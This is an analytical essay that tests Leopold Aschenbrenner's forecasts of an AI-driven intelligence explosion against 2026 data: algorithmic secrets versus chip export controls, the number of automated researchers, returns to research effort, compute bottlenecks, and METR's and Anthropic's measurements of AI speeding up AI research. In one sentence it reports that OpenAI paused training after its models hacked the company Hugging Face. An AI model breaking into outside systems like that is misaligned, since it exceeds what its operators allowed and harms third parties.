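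Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation, an efficiency gain equivalent to roughly 40x a year. But the newer model cost more to run because it wrote much longer reasoning before each answer.

Followers can move this fast because the leader has shown that the goal is reachable, and because they can use distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. Epoch's review cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of the computation. Distillation does not help anyone build a model better than every existing one.

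The catch-up rate is better used to estimate how long a lead lasts. It would be a mistake to put 20x into the formula, which would value a seven-month lead at 5.7x. At 20x a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match a given model after about nine months, and a lab with a third of it after four or five. Both lags are close to those measured for Chinese models, so neither large-scale theft nor equal access to chips is needed to explain how closely those models have followed.

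### Secrets and export controls

Aschenbrenner gives no source or calculation for his 3x figure, which he describes as an increase in what computing power costs Chinese labs. How many chips a lab would lose depends on its budget and on whether it can buy them at all. If its budget is fixed, a threefold price leaves it with a third of the chips. With state money, it could pay the higher price and buy just as many. If it cannot buy chips at any price, it loses more than two-thirds of them.

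If we accept the 3x figure for export controls, their advantage relative to secrets depends on how long the lead in methods is and how fast methods improve. At Aschenbrenner's own rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, secrets are worth more than export controls only if the lead exceeds 11 months. With the lag of six to eight months measured in 2026, secrets would be worth about 2x, less than the controls. With the same lag, the two are about equal if methods improve 6x a year, and secrets are worth more at 10x. His claim that secrets matter far more than chips holds only if the lead is several years or the rate is near the top of the published ranges.

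A threefold gain in training efficiency is also less useful than three times as many chips. A lab can use extra chips to train a larger model, test more ideas or run more copies of a finished system. A better training method helps with the first use but may not help with the last, as the Qwen example shows. Methods for running models more cheaply have also improved efficiency by around 3x a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that gain to distillation, which rivals can also use.

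Export controls on chips also complement secrecy. If the best methods bring large gains only on large clusters, the controls reduce the value of anything China steals. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on computing power, including regulation, could also slow the discovery of new methods. Unlimited chip sales would undo part of the protection a government gained by guarding its secrets.

### A head start that expires

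An algorithmic secret multiplies a lab's effective computing power relative to a rival's only until the rival finds the same method or one that works as well. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is a good test because it was the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. According to an Epoch AI review, DeepSeek came close to o1 within months using less computation, and distillation may have helped.

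The secret behind o1 was worth about 10x in computing power and lasted for months, whereas the formula equates a 10x advantage with a two-year lead at Aschenbrenner's rate. A single new idea can be worth far more than the trend implies for a short time without producing a lasting advantage. But OpenAI had announced o1 and sold access to it, so every competitor knew that the approach worked. A lab that used such a system only for its own research would reveal much less.

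The advantage described in the data wall argument is harder to express in computing power. If a rival's old methods cannot reach some capability at any scale, no number of chips can replace the missing idea, and a figure of 100x understates its value. That value then depends on how long the idea stays exclusive. The experience with o1 is evidence against rivals needing several years to catch up, but it is one case, and a later breakthrough could be harder to rediscover.

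A leader can still keep a constant multiplier by finding new methods as fast as the old ones spread. To hold it at 100x with progress of 0.5 OOMs a year, the leader would have to keep each new method exclusive for four years on average. With an average of seven months, the multiplier stays at 2x. A rival that stole every secret at once would erase it, but the leader would rebuild it over the next seven months unless the rival stole again.

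## Counting automated researchers and the progress they would add

Aschenbrenner expects a lead in methods to become decisive once AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. He estimates how many automated researchers a lab could run once a model can do the job, then how much faster they would improve algorithms. The number of researchers is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, but the result depends more on how strongly progress responds to extra effort.

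### A chip budget divided by a machine's wage

In the footnotes to *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner supposes that a lab will have tens of millions of chips by 2027, counted in units of Nvidia's older A100. An A100 cost about $1 an hour. OpenAI charged about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought 33,000 tokens. If a chip earns back its rent and no more, it produces 33,000 tokens an hour:

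30 million chips × $1 × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

A trillion tokens an hour is the output of 167 million human-equivalent researchers, at 6,000 tokens an hour each. Aschenbrenner rounds this up to 200 million, then sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million. Without the rounding, 83 million would be left.

A shorter version of the same calculation uses prices. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, an automated researcher's 6,000 tokens an hour cost 18 cents. Half of the 30 million chips cost $15 million an hour, or about $130 billion a year.

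headcount = hourly chip budget / cost of one hour of human-equivalent work

Aschenbrenner assumes that the wage stays at 18 cents as models improve. He reasons that better algorithms offset the higher cost of running larger models. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, model size grows only with the square root of training compute, so running costs rise by half as many OOMs as training compute. He attributes about half of the growth in effective compute to algorithms, and if those gains also make models cheaper to run, the two effects roughly cancel.

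Prices from 2026 give very different wages. One attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. That is $4.25 per hour of expert work if the attempt succeeded, and more if it fell short. At $4.25, the headcount falls to 3.5 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19 an attempt, or 6 cents an hour, but it didn't get as far. Hacking isn't AI research, so neither wage is a forecast. Still, an hour of difficult work can cost over 20 times Aschenbrenner's figure, partly because an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own) must also read, and his calculation includes only the cost of what it writes.

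The assumption that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute may matter even more. A model might need to think for much longer than an expert to match the expert's work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers a case in which the first automated researchers need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one second. In that case, ten million systems would do the work of a few thousand people.

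| Assumption | Human-equivalent researchers |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's inputs, without rounding | 83 million |
| 10 million chips instead of 30 million | 28 million |
| Tokens cost the lab half the list price | 167 million |
| $4.25 an hour, as for Claude Opus 4.6 in the network attack | 3.5 million |
| 6 cents an hour, as for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the network attack | 250 million |
| 1,000 seconds of machine thought for one second of expert thought | 83,000 |

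Even if the number of automated researchers started low, it would grow quickly. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At that rate, a lab that could afford 83,000 researchers of a given quality could, one year later, afford between 400,000 and 1.1 million on the same budget.

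Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each wrote without pause at five times human speed, they would amount to 150,000 human-equivalents. But these agents still need people to direct them, while Aschenbrenner's 100 million are meant to work on their own.

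### Fewer copies, running faster

A lab can also run fewer automated researchers at higher speed. Chips that run fewer copies of a model at once can generate each copy's text faster, but they generate less text in total. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, that a lab can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast. At k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so the lab keeps a fifth of its total output.

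Aschenbrenner supposes that copies start at about five times human speed and that k is about 5. He concludes that a lab could run about a million researchers at roughly 100 times human speed. But he defined human-equivalents by the tokens they produce, so a copy that writes five times as fast as a person already counts as five of them. His 100 million human-equivalents are therefore 20 million copies:

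20 million / 125 = 160,000 copies, each at 5 × 25 = 125 times human speed

For a speed of exactly 100x, k is about 4.5 and about 220,000 copies remain. Aschenbrenner's figure of about a million copies requires all 100 million to be separate copies that already run at five times human speed (100 million divided by 125 is 800,000), which counts the fivefold speed twice. Even if the lab also used the half of its chips that he set aside for experiments, it could run only 320,000 copies at k = 5.

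A lab might still accept the loss of output in exchange for speed, because some work has to be done in order. If a line of thought takes one person a year, twenty million people can't finish it in a week, but one copy running at 100x human speed can finish it in under four days. The extra speed helps less when the next step is to wait for an experiment.

Aschenbrenner also expects 100 million researchers at 100x speed "not long after" automation begins. They would produce as many tokens as 10 billion researchers working at human speed, a hundred times his headcount. He expects the automated researchers to make up this hundredfold difference themselves, and points out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast with similar scores on reasoning tests. At the price trends that Genewein and colleagues cite, a hundredfold saving takes about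 two to three years. If research ran ten times as fast, it would take two to three and a half months. That estimate is probably too short, since part of the fall in prices came from better hardware and competition between sellers.

### From a million times the effort to ten times the pace

Having multiplied the research staff of a leading lab by about a million, Aschenbrenner claims only a tenfold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, and calls that conservative if anything. A power law is the usual way to relate the two:

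increase in pace = (increase in effort)^λ

If a million-fold increase in effort makes research ten times faster, the exponent λ is 1/6, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 12 percent. Economists call the reason "stepping on toes", meaning that people who work at the same time repeat each other's work or need results a colleague doesn't have yet.

With such a low exponent, errors in the headcount have little effect on the pace, so Aschenbrenner is right that the exact number of researchers doesn't matter much. If a leading lab has 300 researchers today, 83 million automated ones would raise the pace about 8x, 3.5 million would raise it 5x, and 83,000 would raise it 2.5x. Counting the speed of the copies twice, an error of a factor of five, changes the pace by about a quarter.

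The projected pace depends heavily on the exponent λ. With λ = 1/10, a million-fold increase in effort raises the pace 4x, and with λ = 1/3 it raises it 100x. Aschenbrenner didn't estimate λ from data. The value of 1/6 follows from his judgment that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of each unit of experiment compute, so the tenfold pace is an assumption that the number of researchers does little to support. A smooth curve may also be wrong if a shortage of computing power for experiments puts a hard limit on the pace.

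### When progress feeds itself

The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of researchers. But a better algorithm also lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, who then find the next improvement sooner. This effect is opposed by the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Aschenbrenner asks which is stronger, that is, whether each tenfold gain in algorithms takes more or less than ten times the research effort of the one before.

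Forethought explains the contest with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers, the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and the total time approaches eight months however many doublings follow. In reality, progress would hit physical limits long before it became infinite.

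Economists summarize this in a number r, the returns to research effort, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Aschenbrenner supplies the figures for a rough estimate. Half an OOM a year makes algorithms 100 times as efficient in four years, and he guesses that the research staff of a leading lab grew about tenfold in that time. If staff had been growing at that rate for a while, cumulative effort also grew tenfold:

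r = log(100) / log(10) = 2

How quickly progress then speeds up depends on λ as well. When software doubles, the lab has twice the researchers, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ. But ideas have also become harder. In the past, keeping the pace steady through one doubling of software took 2^(1/r) times the effort, and that much extra effort is worth a factor of 2^(λ/r) in pace. Each doubling of software therefore changes the pace by:

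2^(λ − λ/r)

The table applies this to the 5 OOMs of algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner expects in a year, starting from his tenfold pace. λ is 1 in the middle column, as in Forethought's model, which leaves out the stepping-on-toes effect. It is 1/6 in the last column.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Time for 5 OOMs if twice the researchers double the pace | Time for 5 OOMs if twice the researchers add 12 percent |
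|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 8,000 years | 3 years |
| 0.7 | 28 years | 19 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.4 | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 1.6 months | 7 months |

Most of the dispute about intelligence explosions concerns the middle column, where the outcome depends on whether r is above 1. Aschenbrenner's own figures belong in the last column. There the feedback is weak whether r is above or below 1, and even an r of 0.7, which counts as a fizzle, produces a decade of progress in 19 months. Most of the speedup comes from the initial jump to a tenfold pace. A reader who accepts that jump can be quite skeptical about r and still expect something close to his forecast. Without the jump, a high r does little to support the forecast unless λ is also high.

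Aschenbrenner makes a similar point when he distinguishes a growth effect from a level effect. A country that raised science spending from 1 to 20 percent of GDP would grow much faster for decades, until diminishing returns slowed it. In the same model, a one-time increase in research effort eventually lifts algorithms above their old trend by a factor of (increase in effort)^r, even with no feedback. For a million-fold increase to add 5 OOMs, r needs to be only 5/6, and an r of 0.5 would still add 3 OOMs.

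The number of automated researchers does matter here. With 3.5 million instead of 100 million, effort rises about 12,000-fold, and r would have to be 1.2 to produce the same 5 OOMs. The formula also gives only the eventual gain, and a level effect that takes 20 years to arrive would not help a country trying to win a race in one year.

### Estimates of the returns

Aschenbrenner's r of 2 depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. If his guess about staff is right, the slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured, 2.1x a year, gives an r of 1.3, and the 6x a year from Ho and colleagues' 2025 study gives 3.1. If Whitfill is right that progress could be as much as nine times slower than the standard estimate, r could be as low as 0.2. The staff figure is also uncertain, since Aschenbrenner says it is unclear whether staff grew even tenfold after adjusting for quality. If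 effective staff had grown 30-fold, his r would be 1.4.

Forethought draws mainly on Epoch AI's studies of how research effort and efficiency grew together in various fields. The median estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

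These studies count only gains in efficiency. Forethought raises the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and possibly by another factor of two for new abilities, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, whereas the number of chips stays fixed in a purely software-driven explosion. That range includes the dividing line of 1. Forethought concludes that such an explosion is "at least decently likely" and that nobody can be confident either way.

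The two adjustments are not equally trustworthy. Better training after the main run makes models more useful, but the factors of two are rough guesses. The reduction for fixed hardware is also a guess, but it addresses a real gap in the evidence, since every past estimate comes from a period when computing power was growing. Aschenbrenner cites related work by Epoch AI and by Tom Davidson, who also worked on the Forethought report, so their agreement with him isn't independent support.

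To estimate how large the explosion might be, Forethought puts the current doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and supposes that full automation shortens it to one month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. With r = 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures assume that twice the researchers do twice the work, as in the middle column of the table above. The long training runs that new models need would probably slow the fastest cases, although a lab could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

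How far the process could go is largely guesswork. Aschenbrenner rules out 25 OOMs, since a lab could then train GPT-4 with a handful of calculations, but he sees no obstacle to 5. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* based its limits on interviews with people who guessed how much more efficient software could become than the human brain. In the comments, its author agreed that the uncertainty was much wider than the model allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

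Skeptics doubt that any such feedback lasts. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that sustained growth at an ever-increasing rate is a strong assumption. They add that in natural systems, friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before it becomes vertical. This is a good objection to forecasts of unlimited growth, but Aschenbrenner needs only 5 OOMs. His argument therefore depends on how far growth goes before it slows, which Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows.

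### The last tasks

All of this begins only when AI can do the whole job. If it does a share p of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, then research speeds up by:

1 / (1 − p)

Automating 70 percent of the work makes research 3.3 times as fast, 90 percent makes it 10 times as fast, and 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. Under this relationship, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, a lab can automate most of its work and speed up only modestly, then speed up greatly as it automates the last few tasks.

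Aschenbrenner accepts this. He thinks the last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, which would delay the explosion by a couple of years. But he also expects that by the time AI matches people at its worst task, it will be far better than them at easier ones such as programming, so he thinks the delay would make the eventual jump larger.

Anthropic has already run into the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, the people who review it became the bottleneck. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees by August 2026. But the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 percent of these sessions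 in the autumn of 2025 to 22 percent the following spring. Adding agents doesn't help much when those already running spend most of their time waiting for a person.

### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which grades how much of its own AI research Claude performs. The grades come from Epoch AI and run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, doing large parts of a task under close direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

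IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Because the company's own model was grading its own importance, the grades are weak evidence for the exact figure of 26 percent. The rise from almost nothing in six months is harder to dismiss, unless the grading became much more generous. The index measures who does the work but not how much faster it gets done.

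Anthropic's earlier evidence on automation was thinner. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even its entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests meant to settle the question were already too easy for the model.

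Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic, where it interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models between August 12 and October 29. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent interval was 1.5x to 2.8x, and METR's broader estimate was 1.3x to 3x. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, which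 puts AI's contribution at about 1.7x.

This is consistent with the August report. METR measured how fast the models improved, while Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, and 1.7x is still less than twice as fast. Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, with some saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Both can be true, because if AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole speeds up by about 1.8x.

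METR's estimate is the best available, but outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that details of the speedup would help others go faster. METR warned that its index covers easily verified tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Both problems would make the true acceleration smaller than 1.9x.

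Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions an early September post in which OpenAI gave an update on its efforts to automate research. OpenAI also said in the post that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. Such pauses slow a lab down however much AI helps its researchers.

### Aschenbrenner's slower timetable

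In his more gradual version, Aschenbrenner expects AI that is a capable engineer with blind spots elsewhere to speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. In 2027 or 2028, AI that can do more than 90 percent of a researcher's job would speed up research by 3 times or more, and the pace would reach tenfold in 2028 or 2029.

METR's 1.9x for October 2026 and the 1.7x that it credits to AI are both within the range he gave for that time, which is a good result for a forecast from June 2024. People still direct nearly all of the work, as he expected at this stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor and that this outcome is not inevitable.

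The next stage would require AI to do over 90 percent of a researcher's job. Anthropic's figure of more than 90 percent is not equivalent, because it includes work in which Claude only helps under close direction. The 26 percent that Claude leads is closer to what Aschenbrenner meant, though a person still supervises that work.

Algorithmic progress normally adds half an OOM a year, so a year at 2x the normal pace adds one OOM, a year at 3x adds 1.5, and a year at 10x adds 5. Two-thirds of the gain in his slower timetable therefore comes in its last year. METR's result supports the forecast for the first of those years, when people and AI share the work, but provides little evidence about whether removing the people would raise the pace from 3x to 10x.

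## Whether scarce experiment compute would slow the explosion

A lab that replaced its staff with millions of automated researchers would still have the same chips for experiments. Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without training models with it, so the automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Aschenbrenner ranks this obstacle first. His tenfold pace depends on his judgment that automated researchers could use the same experiment compute at least ten times as productively as people do.

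### Bradbury's objection

Aschenbrenner credits the most compelling form of the objection to his friend James Bradbury. If extra researchers sped up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics who study machine learning should already be speeding it up. Yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading labs produce most of the algorithmic progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics don't have enough computing power.

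Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are good enough to matter, and that until recently most of them didn't work on language models. He says those who now do are unaware of the labs' unpublished methods and often compare a new idea with a badly tuned old one, so nobody can tell whether the new idea is better. He also mentions a rumor that Google DeepMind has far more experiment compute than OpenAI, although it is not far ahead.

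These replies weaken the objection but don't refute it. Academics have less computing power than lab researchers, know less about current methods and work on different topics, so we can't tell from their small contribution which of these holds them back. DeepMind and OpenAI are a better comparison because both have strong researchers and inside knowledge, but a rumor about their chips is poor evidence.

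Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to save computing power in several ways:

- They would test ideas on small models and project the results to large ones. The inventors of the Transformer trained the original on eight chips in a few days.
- They would make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the informative ones would save 3x to 10x on most projects.
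- They would have better intuition. An intern at a leading lab told him that a senior researcher kept rejecting proposed experiments because he could already predict the results. An AI could learn the same skill from millions of past experiments.
- They would make experiments cheaper. Each gain in training efficiency lets the same chips run more of them.

These savings overlap, so multiplying them together to get more than 10x would overstate the total. For example, a lab that skips an experiment because it can predict the result saves nothing more by removing bugs from it. The figure from Aschenbrenner's colleagues is the closest he comes to a measurement, and only its upper end reaches 10x.

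### What 100,000 experiments would be worth

Aschenbrenner says that automated researchers could run 100,000 "GPT-4-level" experiments a year on their lab's training cluster. He gets this from the 5 OOMs of growth in effective compute that he expects in the four years after GPT-4. Only about 3 of those OOMs are chips, and the rest come from better algorithms:

1,000 (more computing power) × 100 (better algorithms) = 100,000

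The cluster could therefore repeat GPT-4's physical training computation only about 1,000 times in the time it took to train GPT-4. Training runs last months, so the cluster could repeat it a few thousand times in a year.

The larger number applies if a lab wants to know whether a new design improves a model as good as GPT-4. But the lab mainly wants to improve its next model, and the largest model it can train has also grown by 5 OOMs, so each GPT-4-level test would be 1/100,000 of that size. In 2023, OpenAI could have used GPT-4's cluster for 100,000 tests at 1/100,000 of GPT-4's size, which is roughly GPT-2 level on Aschenbrenner's scale. At the same size relative to its largest model, the future lab could run no more experiments than OpenAI could then, and it would have 1,000 automated researchers for each experiment.

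Small experiments are often enough to develop algorithmic improvements. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers could have developed half of them on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year.

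But half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they could explain to two changes that help more on larger clusters, and a lab that tested such changes only on small models would underrate them. Their result also means that much of what looked like a steady flow of better ideas may have come from growth in the computation used to train notable models, which rose about fourfold a year. If so, part of the usual 0.5 OOMs a year would disappear once the clusters stopped growing, however many researchers the lab had.

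### A ceiling on the pace

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it gives the pace of algorithmic progress from experiment compute C and research labor L, both measured relative to today:

pace = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows and only the compute term remains. With compute fixed at today's level, the pace then has a ceiling:

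maximum speed-up = (1/α)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 caps the speedup at 2x, and an elasticity of 0.8 caps it at 16x. Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace requires an elasticity of at least about 0.77. The table also includes cases where labor is large but finite.

| Elasticity (σ) | 1,000 times the labor | 1 million times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
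| 0.7 | 4x | 5x | 5x |
| 0.77 | 7x | 10x | 10x |
| 0.8 | 8x | 14x | 16x |
| 0.9 | 17x | 88x | 512x |
| 1 | 32x | 1,000x | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.7 or less, it hardly matters whether a lab has a thousand or a million times today's research labor. The formula also doesn't account for researchers duplicating each other's work when many are active at once; doing so would lower every figure in the table.

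Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. If labs divide their money sensibly, each input's weight is its share of research spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute was the rest and research spending splits the same way, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.8 drops from 16x to 5x, and a tenfold pace requires an elasticity of about 0.85.

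The ceiling can also rise during the explosion. If better algorithms halve the compute an experiment needs, the lab can run twice as many on the same chips. When labor and experiments both double, the pace doubles at any elasticity. This does not help if useful experiments must stay close in size to the largest models, because the same efficiency gains also improve those models, and the experiments have to keep up. What the available data appear to show depends on which of these two views one adopts.

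### Opposite answers from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that a lab buys the cheapest mix of labor and compute that gets its research done. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, such a lab raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. The elasticity is therefore the slope of this line:

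log(compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

The slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labor replaces compute easily and the pace has no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

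Both results come from the same trend in spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace labor. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of comparable size became more expensive relative to wages. If labs spend a growing share of their budgets on such experiments even as the price rises, they probably can't do without them.

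The contrast held up in most of their checks. With DeepMind alone, for which the wage data are best, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which does imply a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling is over 300x, far above what Aschenbrenner needs.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute at every lab in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. But if the raw-compute version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The estimate near zero therefore comes from a more believable model than the estimate of 2.58, but from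 worse data. Neither estimate is strong enough to settle whether Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace is possible.

### Why AI research may differ from a factory

A few months earlier, Tom Davidson had examined the same objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was answering Epoch AI researchers who had taken an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, that range puts the ceiling between roughly 2x and 100x.

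Davidson thinks these elasticities are too low for AI research. Economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms have time to reorganize around whatever is plentiful, and fast automated researchers might do this in days. The estimates measure the effect of having more workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee.

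He also doubts that research needs experiments near the size of the largest models. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is his best argument against the estimate near zero, although the same growth in training runs may also have produced much of the progress.

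Davidson's preferred range for the elasticity is about 0.83 to 1. The low end gives a ceiling of 32x, above Aschenbrenner's 10x. But he reaches this range partly by judging that a ceiling below 10x is implausible, after considering what researchers could do with unlimited labor. Aschenbrenner relies on much the same judgment, so their estimates don't confirm each other.

Even with that range, Davidson puts the chance of gaining 5 OOMs within a year without more hardware at only 10 to 40 percent. Aschenbrenner treats that gain as his main expectation once AI can do the research.

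### What labs spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for its users. The estimate starts from investor documents that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. Epoch doubled the research figure because OpenAI had spread that cost over more than one year. It then added the two figures because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. Whitfill and Wu's figure of one-third comes from the same split.

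The final training runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports similar proportions at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares. Final runs made up 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest covers experiments at various scales, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released, so it overstates the cost of experiments.

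Labs wouldn't spend this much on compute if they could cheaply replace experiments with more thinking. But compute's large share of spending doesn't reveal the elasticity of substitution between the two, because it could reflect either a need for experiments or the low price of compute.

Experiment compute also won't stay fixed, although the ceiling assumes it will. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research and development compute was projected to cost about $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its total compute budget for 2025. More chips would raise the ceiling, but the normal pace of progress already depends on a growing supply.

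### Research on a fixed budget

Researchers have begun to test directly how well AI uses scarce compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, with one H100 chip and up to 40 hours of running time for each attempt. The participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model wrote all the code to limit the effect of programming skill. The human standard was the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 experts.

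The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach the same score (95 percent interval: 1.15x to 4.37x). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' advantage in compute has doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would reach Aschenbrenner's 10x roughly six months after Opus 5.5.

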